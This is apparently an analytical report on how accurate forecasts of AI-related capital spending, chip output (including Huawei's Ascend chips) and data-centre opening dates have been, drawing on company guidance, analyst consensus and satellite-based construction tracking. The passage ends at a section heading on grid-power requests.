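The Australian Bureau of Statistics surveys firms seven times about their investment in each July-to-June financial year. It publishes the first estimate about four months before the year begins and the third soon after it begins. The fourth, fifth and sixth estimates combine money already spent with plans for the remaining months, and the seventh is what firms actually spent.

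Firms' first estimate of a year's investment usually turns out too low, and they raise it as their plans become more definite, as Newsquawk's *Australian Private Capital Expenditure for 2026-27* explains. Comparing a first estimate with last year's actual spending would therefore often wrongly suggest a slump. Statisticians correct for this by calculating a realisation ratio, actual spending divided by estimated spending, for each survey round. They average the ratio over several past years and multiply the new estimate by that average.

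The table shows the method applied to one past year, with money amounts in billions of Australian dollars. Spending in 2025–26 was about A$202 billion, according to the Master Builders Association of NSW.

| Survey round | Estimate for 2025–26 | Realisation ratio | Estimate for 2026–27 | Corrected forecast for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147* | 1.37 | 158* | 217 |
| 2 | 156* | 1.29 | 173 | 224 |
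| 3 | 175 | 1.16 | 201 | 232 |
| 4 | 191 | 1.06 | | |
| 5 | 199* | 1.02 | | |
| 6 | 208 | 0.97 | | |

The third, fourth and sixth estimates for 2025–26 come from Metals Mine's *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, June 2025* (2025), investingLive's *AustralianQ3 Private Capital Expenditure* and CME Group. Figures with an asterisk are calculated from percentage changes, including those in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *New capital expenditure rises 0.4 per cent*. The ratios are approximate, partly because the builders' association reports growth of 10.7% for the year while the bureau reports 11.3% in current prices.

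The three corrected forecasts for 2026–27 rise from 217 to 232. They would have been about the same if firms had only been adding projects at the previous year's pace, so firms' plans have strengthened by more than the upward drift seen a year earlier. The bureau attributed the second increase to data centres, in *Data centre investment drives new capital expenditure*, and the third to data centres and renewable energy, in *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June*.

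Market economists also underestimated this boom. They expected Australian capital spending to grow by 0.5% in the September quarter of 2025, but it grew by 6.4%. For the March quarter of 2026, they expected 1.0% and it grew by 6.5%, according to investingLive's *Australia capex surges on data centre spend but households cut back sharply* (2026). The bureau linked both jumps to data centres. A company that places a server order worth billions knows roughly when it will arrive, and the whole order can arrive in one quarter.

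The forecast of A$232 billion assumes that firms will again add to their plans as much as they did in 2025–26, a boom year. If shortages of power or equipment delay their projects, the ratio will be lower. The totals include mines, wind farms and aircraft, so a ratio for data centres alone could be quite different. But the early estimates for 2025–26 were clearly too low. A planner who had reduced them, as utilities do with requests for grid power, would have made the error larger.

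## Company guidance on AI spending and chip output

The largest AI companies publish investment plans of the kind that surveys collect in confidence. Early each year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta tell investors roughly how much capex to expect, and they update the figure during the year. Microsoft, whose fiscal year runs from July to June, gives no figure for the calendar year. The four companies together spent over $416 billion in 2025, 66% more than in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

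No public agency publishes an independent forecast of this spending, and the IEA's growth figure for 2026 refers to the companies' own budgets. The companies' guidance can therefore be compared mainly with market analysts' average forecast, which investors call the consensus.

### First guidance and later spending

In early 2024, Alphabet and Amazon told investors only that spending would rise. Meta had forecast in October 2023 that it would spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2024. It spent $39.2 billion, based on the accounts in Meta (2026), so the midpoint of its first forecast was 17% too low.

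The table shows the figures all three companies gave for 2025, in billions of dollars, with the error in brackets. Errors for ranges use the midpoint.

| Company | Early 2025 | Summer 2025 | October 2025 | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 75 (−18%) | 85 (−7%) | 91–93 (+1%) | 91.5 |
| Amazon | 105 (−18%) | 118 (−8%) | 125 (−3%) | 128 |
| Meta | 60–65 (−13%) | 66–72 (−4%) | 70–72 (−2%) | 72.2 |

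The later revisions appear in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims $600B in annual capital spending* (2025), Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings*, TheFly and KPRC (2025). Amazon's early figure is its spending rate at the end of 2024, which the company described as representative of the year ahead. Its outcome figure includes only cash spending. Platformonomics also includes finance leases, a way of buying servers on credit, and gets $134.7 billion.

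The October figures look more accurate than they were, because most of the year's spending had already happened. Amazon had spent $89.9 billion by the end of September, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so its full-year guidance of $125 billion implied about $35 billion in the fourth quarter. It spent about $38 billion that quarter, so the implied forecast was 9% too low.

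The companies also raised their 2026 guidance. Final results will come out in early 2027, so the next table compares each company's first figures with the latest ones found.

| Company | First guidance for 2026 | Latest guidance | First compared with latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | −10% |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −9% |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −11% |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Alphabet's first spending range. Amazon announced a figure with its annual results, and Fortune (2026) reported an increase in that figure in July. Meta raised the bottom of its range three times and the top once, and in October it reached the range reported in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

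Alphabet may still fall short of its latest spending range. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $132 billion in the first nine months and needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan. Fourth-quarter spending would have to be 23% to 42% higher than in the third quarter. Spending rose by 14% between the second and third quarters, and another rise of that size would bring the year's total to about $191 billion, above the February guidance but below the October range.

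A simple correction for past errors would not have helped much. The three companies spent 20% more in 2025 than their first guidance implied. Their first guidance for 2026 totaled $505 billion, 10% below the latest combined guidance of $560 billion. Adding 20% raises that total to about $608 billion, 9% above the latest guidance.

Microsoft's guidance has been wrong even over short periods. It expected to spend $30 billion in the quarter to September 2025 but spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), so its guidance was 14% below actual spending. Its finance chief had also expected supply shortages to ease that fiscal year, but they did not. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft slowed some data-centre construction in late 2024, then told investors that capex growth would slow, but reversed that guidance a quarter later.

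Companies may have a reason to give low initial spending guidance. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it announced that it might spend $205 billion, up from a previous maximum of $190 billion, according to Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (2026). A finance chief who expects that reaction might prefer to reveal an increase in stages. But surprisingly strong demand and rising prices would also lead to repeated upward revisions, so the revisions do not show that companies deliberately understated their plans.

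### How the analysts compare

Analysts made larger errors in the same direction. *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) collected early forecasts of the four companies' combined spending. Kindig runs an investment firm that owns Nvidia shares, so Kindig benefits if investors expect the boom to continue. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Early forecast | Spending | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
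| 2024 | 200 | 250 | −20% |
| 2025 | 253, in September 2024 | 410 | −38% |
| 2026 | 284, in September 2024 | 732.5, by guidance in August 2026 | −61% |

Kindig divides the 2025 miss by the forecast instead of the outcome, which gives a larger figure of 62%. The 2026 forecast was also made further in advance than the 2025 one, so a larger error is unsurprising.

The forecast horizon explains only part of the error. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected spending to grow by about 20% that year, but it grew by more than 50%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Even forecasts made within weeks of the companies' first guidance were therefore at least 20% too low.

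The fairest comparison of company and analyst forecasts comes from early February 2026, just after Alphabet, Amazon and Meta published their guidance. The midpoints totaled $505 billion, while analysts had been expecting $371 billion, by Kindig's count. Measured against the latest combined guidance, the companies were 10% too low and the analysts 34% too low. This fits the theory that companies have an advantage in forecasting their own actions, in this case less than a year ahead.

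Even analysts who had already noticed the pattern underestimated the guidance. Chalfin and Pugh (2026), of the research firm CreditSights, wrote in *Tech* that their forecasts for all three companies had been well above the consensus, but the guidance was higher still. They raised their estimate for the top five companies from about $620 billion to $750 billion within a month.

Once companies publish guidance, analysts' forecasts are no longer independent of it. *AI Overdrive* (Finviz) reports that the consensus forecast for 2026 rose by $127 billion, to $667 billion, during a single round of results. *Microsoft and Meta earnings previews* (Otto, 2026) reports that in April 2026 analysts expected Meta to spend nearly $125 billion. That was the midpoint of Meta's own range, which Meta then raised. An analyst's forecast made in March therefore partly repeats what companies announced in February,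 so only forecasts made before the announcement are a clean test of analysts' accuracy.

By August 2026, analysts had raised their fiscal 2027 spending estimates for five companies by an average of 183%, compared with a usual 33% over the past decade. The average, from Dow Jones, weights each company equally. Estimates rose by 266% for Alphabet, from $82 billion to $301 billion, by 262% for Oracle, and by 78% for Microsoft.

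These revisions can't yet be counted as errors, because nobody knows what the companies will spend in fiscal 2027. But they do show that the bias in analysts' long-range estimates was unstable. Raising the original Alphabet estimate by the usual 33% would have given $109 billion, little more than a third of what analysts now expect.

Over one year, a planner could have got closer by raising analysts' forecasts to account for their past error than by believing the companies. In early 2025, analysts forecast that the four companies would spend $280 billion, but the companies spent $410 billion, or 46% more. Raising the February 2026 consensus for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta by 46% gives $543 billion, 3% below those companies' latest guidance. This correction is based on one year and a slightly different group of companies, so its success may be luck.

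### A trend line as the benchmark

Neither source did well against a simple extrapolation in 2025. The four companies' spending grew 62% in 2024, to just over $250 billion. The same growth rate in 2025 would have given about $405 billion, 1% below actual spending.

Spending by Alphabet, Amazon and Meta grew by 70% in 2025, based on Platformonomics' figures. Another 70% increase would take it to $507 billion in 2026, compared with the companies' combined first guidance of $505 billion. At least at that date, the companies' inside knowledge of budgets and orders did not make their total more accurate than the trend.

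The same rule failed badly in 2024. Hyperscaler spending had fallen from $159 billion in 2022 to $154 billion in 2023, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Repeating that fall would have given a forecast 38% below the $241 billion spent in 2024, while analysts' forecasts were 20% too low. Extrapolation works while growth is steady, but companies should know about a turning point before it shows up in the trend.

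Analysts have repeatedly forecast that spending growth was about to slow, much as the IEA did for solar power. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs reported that annual spending growth had reached 75% in the third quarter and that analysts expected it to fall to 25% by the end of 2026. But Alphabet's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 114% higher than a year earlier. Vanguard's chart of consensus forecasts shows spending of about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in each of the following three years.

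There is now a stronger reason to expect capex growth to slow. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of the cash its business generated, and it sold new shares and borrowed to cover the gap. Amazon and Meta also reported spending more cash than they brought in. The companies can keep borrowing, but they can't finance 70% annual growth in capex from revenue that grows much more slowly. Goldman Sachs' strategists still consider the 2027 consensus "likely too conservative".

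### What a capex forecast leaves out

Companies choose their own spending, so accurate capex guidance shows that a company kept to its budget but is little evidence of whether it correctly foresaw demand for AI. If a company raises its budget halfway through the year, its earlier guidance looks worse even if the increase was a sound decision.

Price changes are the other difficulty in estimating compute from spending. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 budget because memory had become more expensive, as Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* also reports. If higher prices account for the whole increase, Amazon will get the same equipment it planned in February, and its first guidance was 9% too low in dollars but about right in compute. An analyst who converted the new budget into chips at the old prices would then overestimate the number of chips by 10%.

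Higher component prices affected Microsoft as well as Amazon. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that these prices were included in its $41 billion of capex for the latest quarter, but did not say how much they added. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase in spending in 2026 reflects more computing power.

The size of a forecast error also depends on how capex is defined. Finance leases accounted for about a quarter of Microsoft's spending in 2025, or $29 billion, by Platformonomics' count. In January 2026 analysts expected Microsoft to spend $97.7 billion in the fiscal year to June, according to S&P Global (2026), but Microsoft had spent $34.9 billion, including leases, in the first quarter of that fiscal year. The analysts were apparently forecasting only cash purchases, so comparing their forecast with spending that includes leases would make it look far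 too low.

The same capex figure can represent quite different amounts of compute at different companies. Some AI infrastructure never enters a company's capex. Meta moved its Hyperion campus into a separate $27 billion venture, of which it owns 20%, and will record its payments for using the data centres as operating costs. Amazon's capex, by contrast, includes warehouses, trucks and satellites, and its cloud division accounted for only 72% of the total in 2025.

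### Chipmakers' next quarter and their distant markets

Nvidia publishes a revenue forecast for the coming quarter. Its revenue beat the forecast in all 11 quarters from May 2023 to January 2026. The forecast was 19% too low for the first of these quarters ($11 billion, against actual revenue of $13.5 billion) and 5% too low for the last ($65 billion, against $68.1 billion). On average, the forecasts were about 7% too low.

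Nvidia gives each revenue forecast a range of plus or minus 2%, and revenue exceeded the top of that range in all 11 quarters. The range therefore does not reflect the real uncertainty. The consistent underestimation is easy to adjust for, and it fits the incentive to forecast low for the next quarter.

Chipmakers' long-range figures are much harder to score. In October 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company could see $500 billion of orders for its Blackwell and Rubin chips through the end of 2026. In March 2026 he spoke of at least $1 trillion through 2027. The second figure covers an extra year, so it does not mean expectations for the same period doubled. Customers can also postpone orders, and an order total does not show how many chips they will receive each quarter.

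It can be unclear which companies a spending figure covers. In August 2025 Huang repeatedly put the annual capex of the top four hyperscalers at $600 billion. SiliconANGLE found that this was nearly $200 billion more than the companies' own guidance. Nvidia then said the figure covered data-centre infrastructure across the whole industry. For the four companies in 2025, $600 billion was 44% too high. Checking the figure for the whole industry would require a different measure of actual spending, which Nvidia did not specify.

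Kindig writes that analysts' estimate of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue rose from about $245 billion in mid-2025 to $561.5 billion in August 2026. But the chart behind these figures tracks the estimate for the "next fiscal year", which moves forward when a new fiscal year begins. Part of the rise, including some of the roughly $90 billion jump in early February, may therefore come from switching to a later year.

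TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, has a better view of total supply than Nvidia because it also makes chips for Nvidia's rivals. Planners can use its capacity to check forecasts of power demand. In January 2025, TSMC expected its total revenue in dollars to grow by about 25% that year. It grew by 36%, so actual revenue was higher than forecast, and the forecast level was about 8% too low.

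TSMC projected in January 2025 that its revenue from AI chips would grow by around 45% a year over the five years from 2024. A year later it raised this to between 55% and 60%. Growth of 45% a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 over five years, and growth of 57% multiplies it by 9.5, so the revision raised the forecast for 2029, which is still three years away, by about half.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, has revised its market forecasts much more. In June 2023 it expected the market for AI processors in data centres to reach $150 billion in 2027. That December it raised its 2027 forecast to $400 billion. In October 2024 it projected $500 billion for 2028, and in November 2025 it projected $1 trillion for 2030, but for a wider market that includes ordinary processors and networking.

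Only the first two forecasts can be compared directly, and the second, made six months later, is 2.7 times the first. The first was clearly too low. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached about $194 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, and exceeded $150 billion even without networking equipment. AMD underestimated the market even though, as a seller, it had a reason to exaggerate it.

AMD's forecasts for ordinary server processors changed almost as fast. Kindig reports that in November 2025 AMD expected that market to grow by 18% a year, and that by August 2026 it expected growth of over 50% a year through 2030. Over four years, growth of 18% a year would almost double the market, while 50% would multiply it by about five. Nvidia's guidance for the next three months is usually within several percent of the actual result, while AMD's forecast for a market several years away has changed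 by a factor of two or more within a year. A single accuracy score for industry forecasts would cover both chipmakers and hide most of this difference.

### The dispute over Huawei's output

The most direct test of an official forecast involves Huawei's Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

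Accounts from people close to Huawei suggested higher output. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company planned to make 100,000 of its newest chip, the 910C, and 300,000 older 910Bs that year. In September Bloomberg reported a plan for about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, so the official ceiling would have been at least a third too low even without counting 910Bs.

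Both estimates come from interested parties. The Commerce Department enforces the export controls, and low Chinese output suggests they work. Huawei benefits if customers and foreign governments believe it can supply chips in large numbers. These incentives are a reason to look at how analysts estimate output, though they don't prove that either figure is wrong.

They start with the silicon wafers that a factory processes. Each wafer holds many copies of a chip's main piece of silicon, called a die, and the yield is the share of dies that work. The 910C contains two dies, and some assembled chips fail during packaging. The calculation is therefore:

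chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × share surviving packaging ÷ dies per chip

Suppose a factory processes 24,000 wafers a year with 80 dies on each, and 75% of the assembled chips survive packaging. These numbers are invented. The factory would produce 144,000 two-die chips a year at a die yield of 20%, and 288,000 at 40%. If an official assumed the first yield and an analyst assumed the second, the official's estimate would fall below the 200,000 ceiling and the analyst's above it, even if they agreed on everything else.

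Outsiders have little direct evidence of the yield at the Chinese manufacturer SMIC or of how many wafers it sets aside for Huawei. A manufacturer can discard faulty dies or sell partly working ones as slower chips, so even two engineers with the same factory data may report different yields.

Stockpiles cause a larger disagreement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, despite US restrictions. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so if 75% survive packaging, 2 million dies are enough for 750,000 chips. With these dies, Huawei could have delivered several times as many chips as SMIC's output alone would allow.

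Kessler referred to production capacity. If he meant chips made from Chinese-produced dies, his estimate could be right even if Huawei sold far more than 200,000 chips. If he meant all the chips Huawei could assemble, the stockpile makes his estimate look much too low. The distinction matters for policy because new production indicates how much output China can sustain, while total deliveries determine how much computing power its AI developers have now.

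Memory also limits production of Huawei's 910C, which needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory to feed data to the processor quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, but Huawei had bought foreign supplies beforehand. A stockpile of 1.2 million stacks, for example, would be enough for only 150,000 910Cs, however many good dies Huawei had. Once the stockpile runs out, output depends on Chinese memory makers, so a forecast based only on wafers would be too high.

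Records of finished data centres offer some independent evidence. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. This helps to show what Huawei has installed at one site, but not how many chips it made in 2025, because chips may go to other sites or sit in storage, and a site's capacity depends on its mix of 910Bs and 910Cs.

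A firm count would require Huawei's shipment records, separated by chip model and by the origin of the dies, and a rule for whether a 910C counts as one chip or two. Without those records, analysts can narrow the range for 2025 but will probably keep disagreeing about whether the official estimate was wrong.

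## Announced data-centre opening dates checked against construction

Data-centre construction is easier to observe than chip shipments, because anyone who buys satellite images can compare a campus's progress with the opening date its developer announced. But there is no official record of when data centres open. The EIA has published monthly data on new US power plants since 2015, and SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* points out that data centres have no equivalent. Most of the evidence on opening dates therefore comes from private trackers, several of which sell their data.

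### From cleared land to working chips

SynMax, which analyses satellite images for energy and shipping clients, checks each site for land clearing, the first structures and the end of construction. It then estimates the earliest, median and latest completion dates from how long earlier projects took. One site had a proposed opening date of 30 June 2026, but SynMax did not see land being cleared there until 3 September 2025. The median project takes about 18 months from clearing to completion, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. At that pace, the site would be finished around March 2027.

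A finished building still needs power, cooling, server racks and network cables before it can operate as a data centre. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling and power equipment are still missing. Drones with thermal cameras can check whether a data centre is operating, because running servers give off heat. SynMax used one to confirm that the first two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, were running.

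Neither method shows how many chips are inside a data centre. Some companies call a site "operational" when it is drawing power, and others when its computing clusters are online.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's capacity from outside. Researchers first collect permits and company statements. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the backup diesel generators, whose combined output often matches the site's peak demand. The researchers then count the cooling units on a satellite image, estimate each unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, and calculate:

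IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies. To estimate the number of chips, it divides IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. If Epoch AI doesn't know the chip type, it infers the type from the chips the owner had bought about three months earlier.

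Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these comparisons were not an independent test.

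Epoch AI thinks its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If it estimates 1 GW, the true value would usually be between 0.7 and 1.4 GW, so the estimated date when a campus passed 1 GW can be off by months. Misidentifying cooling equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, so Epoch AI can't use its model on them.

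Even the capacity running now can be hard to determine. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings at Abilene were operating, with a capacity of 0.6 GW. Five days later, a post by Oracle, which runs the site for OpenAI, implied that only about 0.3 GW was running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Epoch AI cut its count to two buildings. Its first estimate was too high by a factor of about two, even though it had more sources for Abilene than it has for most sites.

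Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It includes planned data centres only if construction has begun and completion looks likely. The database is therefore useful for measuring delays at large projects already under way, but not for estimating how many announced projects never start.

### SynMax's test of 168 opening dates

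SynMax took a list of opening dates as it stood on 8 September 2025 and later checked the outcomes. The list came from IIR Energy, a research firm that partners with SynMax. It contained 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that were due to open by 30 June 2026.

About 5.5 GW of the 11 GW listed opened on time, a realisation ratio of 0.5. But about 10 GW opened in total, because projects added to the database after September supplied another 5.3 GW. A forecast of the full 11 GW would therefore have been 10% too high, while a forecast of 5.5 GW, which correctly assumed that half the listed capacity would be late, would have been 45% too low.

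IIR's total was nearly right because late projects and projects missing from its list happened to be about the same size. In investment surveys, errors cancel because some firms overspend and others underspend. Here, late projects always lower the outcome relative to the forecast and missing projects always raise it, so a longer list would not bring the two closer to balance. If IIR had found more of the missing projects in September, its total would have been further above the outcome.

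Most of the missing projects were probably already under construction when the list was compiled, because they opened within ten months of its date and the median project takes 18 months to build. If so, the compilers overlooked building sites, and satellite searches could find many of them. An accurate national total is little help to a utility, which needs to know whether the campus in its own area will open.

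SynMax also tested whether it could use its images to identify which listed dates would be missed. It compared each listed date with its own forecast for the project. The table shows the share of capacity that SynMax says it identified correctly. SynMax explains that "correctly" in the first row means the capacity missed its listed date, and the other rows make most sense read the same way.

| Listed date compared with SynMax's forecast | Projects | Capacity | Correctly identified | Average shift |
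|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before its earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 99% | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 106 days |
| Before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 69% | 192 days |

On this reading, 5.2 GW of the 7.5 GW in the last row opened late. Across the whole list 5.5 GW was late, so only 0.3 GW (about 9%) of the other 3.5 GW missed its date. The images therefore seem to have been quite a good guide to which dates would be missed.

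The figures are not fully consistent. The 5.5 GW that opened on time and the 5.3 GW of additions add up to 10.8 GW, but the total is given as 10 GW. If the additions and the total are right, only 4.7 GW opened on time, and 31% of the capacity outside the last row was late, rather than 9%. The first two rows should also add up to the third, but they contain 51 projects and the third contains 100. The note "within 90 days" on each row may explain the difference.

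SynMax says accuracy at its median date was near 50%, as it should be for the midpoint of a range, but it reports 69%. The 69% covers projects whose listed dates fell before the median, and if the forecasts are good, more than half of those projects should finish after their listed dates. To test the median, SynMax would have to report how many of the 168 projects were finished before their median dates.

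SynMax sells these forecasts, and the article ends with a sales contact. The comparison is a single test that starts in the middle of a boom. The 168 outcomes are not independent, because a shortage of transformers or electricians would delay many projects at once. The comparison is still valuable because SynMax kept the September list fixed.

### Warnings about 2026 and 2027

In April 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, using data from SynMax, that about 40% of US data-centre projects due that year were at risk of missing their dates by more than three months. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes two Texas sites for OpenAI. In Shackelford County, workers had cleared land for six of ten planned buildings but had visibly started only one. In Milam County, crews were also working on only one building.

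OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the developer of the Milam site, all denied any delay. The dispute is partly about what was due. Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole Shackelford campus. According to Epoch AI, the developer had promised only to hand the first building to its tenant by late 2026, and the chips would start running after that. Epoch AI expected the full campus in late 2028. Oracle could therefore be on schedule even if the site did no computing in 2026.

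The 40% warning can't be fully checked until the end of March 2027, because a site due in December 2026 will be more than three months late only if it is still closed then. SynMax's own back-check of projects due by June found half the capacity late, which suggests that the warning was not exaggerated. However, *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reported in October that many of the largest sites, including Abilene, were on time. All three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival forecast.

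Sightline Climate (2026), another data firm, counted about 140 large data centres due worldwide in 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and developers had announced the other 11 GW but not started building it. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late, according to Latitude Media. But it gives a typical construction time of 12 to 18 months, so nearly all of the unstarted 11 GW, which was 69% of the total, should have been late. Sightline's lower forecast implies that it either expected many projects to be built unusually fast or suspected that some had started without its knowledge.

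Sightline probably missed a good deal of construction, although the firms cover different sets of projects. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reported in SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. SynMax counted about 10 GW opening across the wider market by June 2026, about half of it from projects missing from the September list. Sightline recorded nearly 6 GW for the whole of 2025, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

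Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that Sightline's list contains too many projects that were never realistic. One developer announced a 400 MW campus in June 2025, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a customer. SemiAnalysis says it leaves such projects out of its near-term forecasts. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

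These small revisions are not evidence of accuracy, because a stable forecast can still be wrong. SemiAnalysis also says it "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running at the end of 2026. It wrote this in June, when the figure matched CoreWeave's guidance but the outcome was not yet known.

In May 2026 JPMorgan found that over 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction and that another 7% was delayed, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by C3 News Mag. A project due in December 2027 still had 19 months left at that point, slightly more than the median construction time, so the figure didn't mean that 60% would be late.

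By August, IIR listed about 37 GW for 2027, but developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it. At the median pace, a project that started clearing on 4 August would finish in February 2028. SynMax expected 2027 completions in the low 20s of gigawatts. That is more than the 17 GW for which clearing had begun, so its forecast allows for fast builds or for projects missing from the list.

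Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) similarly forecast that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years would open on time. SemiAnalysis is much more optimistic. In October it counted over 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses, all due in 2027, and forecast 50 GW of new capacity worldwide. SynMax's forecast covers only the United States, so they could both be right.

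### Named campuses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave its own forecasts of when five large US campuses would reach 1 GW of total facility power, based on construction progress, permits and company statements. The outcomes come from later Epoch AI records and from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, which also uses satellite images.

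| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | Passed 1 GW in March |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | February 2026 | Roughly 0.7 GW in April |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | Second half of its computing power due in mid-June |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | Roughly 0.9 GW at the end of May |
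| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | Last two buildings moved to November |

The figures for Colossus 2 and Prometheus are converted from Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at Abilene's ratio of 1.2 GW per million H100-equivalents. The conversion is inexact because sites differ in chips and cooling, so Prometheus may have reached 1 GW in May as forecast. The other four were probably two to four months late, even though Epoch AI made the forecasts only two to eight months ahead and could see the buildings.

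All four errors were in the same direction. Epoch AI may have picked up some of the developers' optimism from permits and company statements. Its forecast for the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin was closer. Epoch AI expected that phase to start in March 2026, recorded no computing capacity there in late January, and counted 450,000 H100-equivalents by 16 April.

Whether the Abilene campus opened on time depends on which buildings and which published date one checks. Crusoe, the developer, began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operating, the shortest time Cleanview has measured. It started the next two in March 2025 and planned, according to building permits, to finish them in March 2026. In April, SynMax considered Abilene on track, according to Delfineo (2026). Epoch AI dated the opening of the second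 pair to 23 May, but Cleanview reported that they were still not online in June.

These delays are short compared with those at some newer developers. DataOne, which is building a campus in Vineland, New Jersey, for the cloud company Nebius, promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from satellite images that about 25 MW was running in mid-December, so the realisation ratio at the deadline was about 0.25. The project had not been abandoned, but its schedule was extreme. DataOne had promised the first 50 MW in four months, and it took 10 to 11, which is still fast for the industry.

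Fermi America raised $746 million in October 2025 to build what it called the world's largest data centre. By April 2026 the project was at least a year behind the schedule in the company's share-offering documents, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026).

Experienced, well-funded developers can still face long delays. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver its New Mexico campus for OpenAI in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis does not expect the campus to have power until 2029. The campus needs a new gas pipeline. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of its route. Knuhtsen and colleagues found this problem in regulatory filings, and satellite images of the buildings would not have shown it.

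Early openings are much rarer in these records. The developer of the 72 MW Blyth Cambois data centre in Northumberland, England, gave 2029 as the date for its first phase. SynMax found that the land was already clear and now expects the phase to be ready by the end of 2027, but it has not opened yet. Abilene's first two buildings may also have opened before their official date. Crusoe says they became operational on 30 September 2025, while IIR says 31 July.

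## Requests for grid power and how planners discount them

Developers often ask a utility for power before clearing any land, so these requests are among the earliest signs of where data centres may open. The requests also greatly exceed what developers build. As of May 2026, the large customers in Georgia Power's pipeline could need up to 68 GW by 2032, according to *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*, by RMI, a clean-energy research group. That is roughly four times the utility's record peak demand. More than 60 GW of the pipeline had no binding contract or payment behind it.

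### From a request to a forecast

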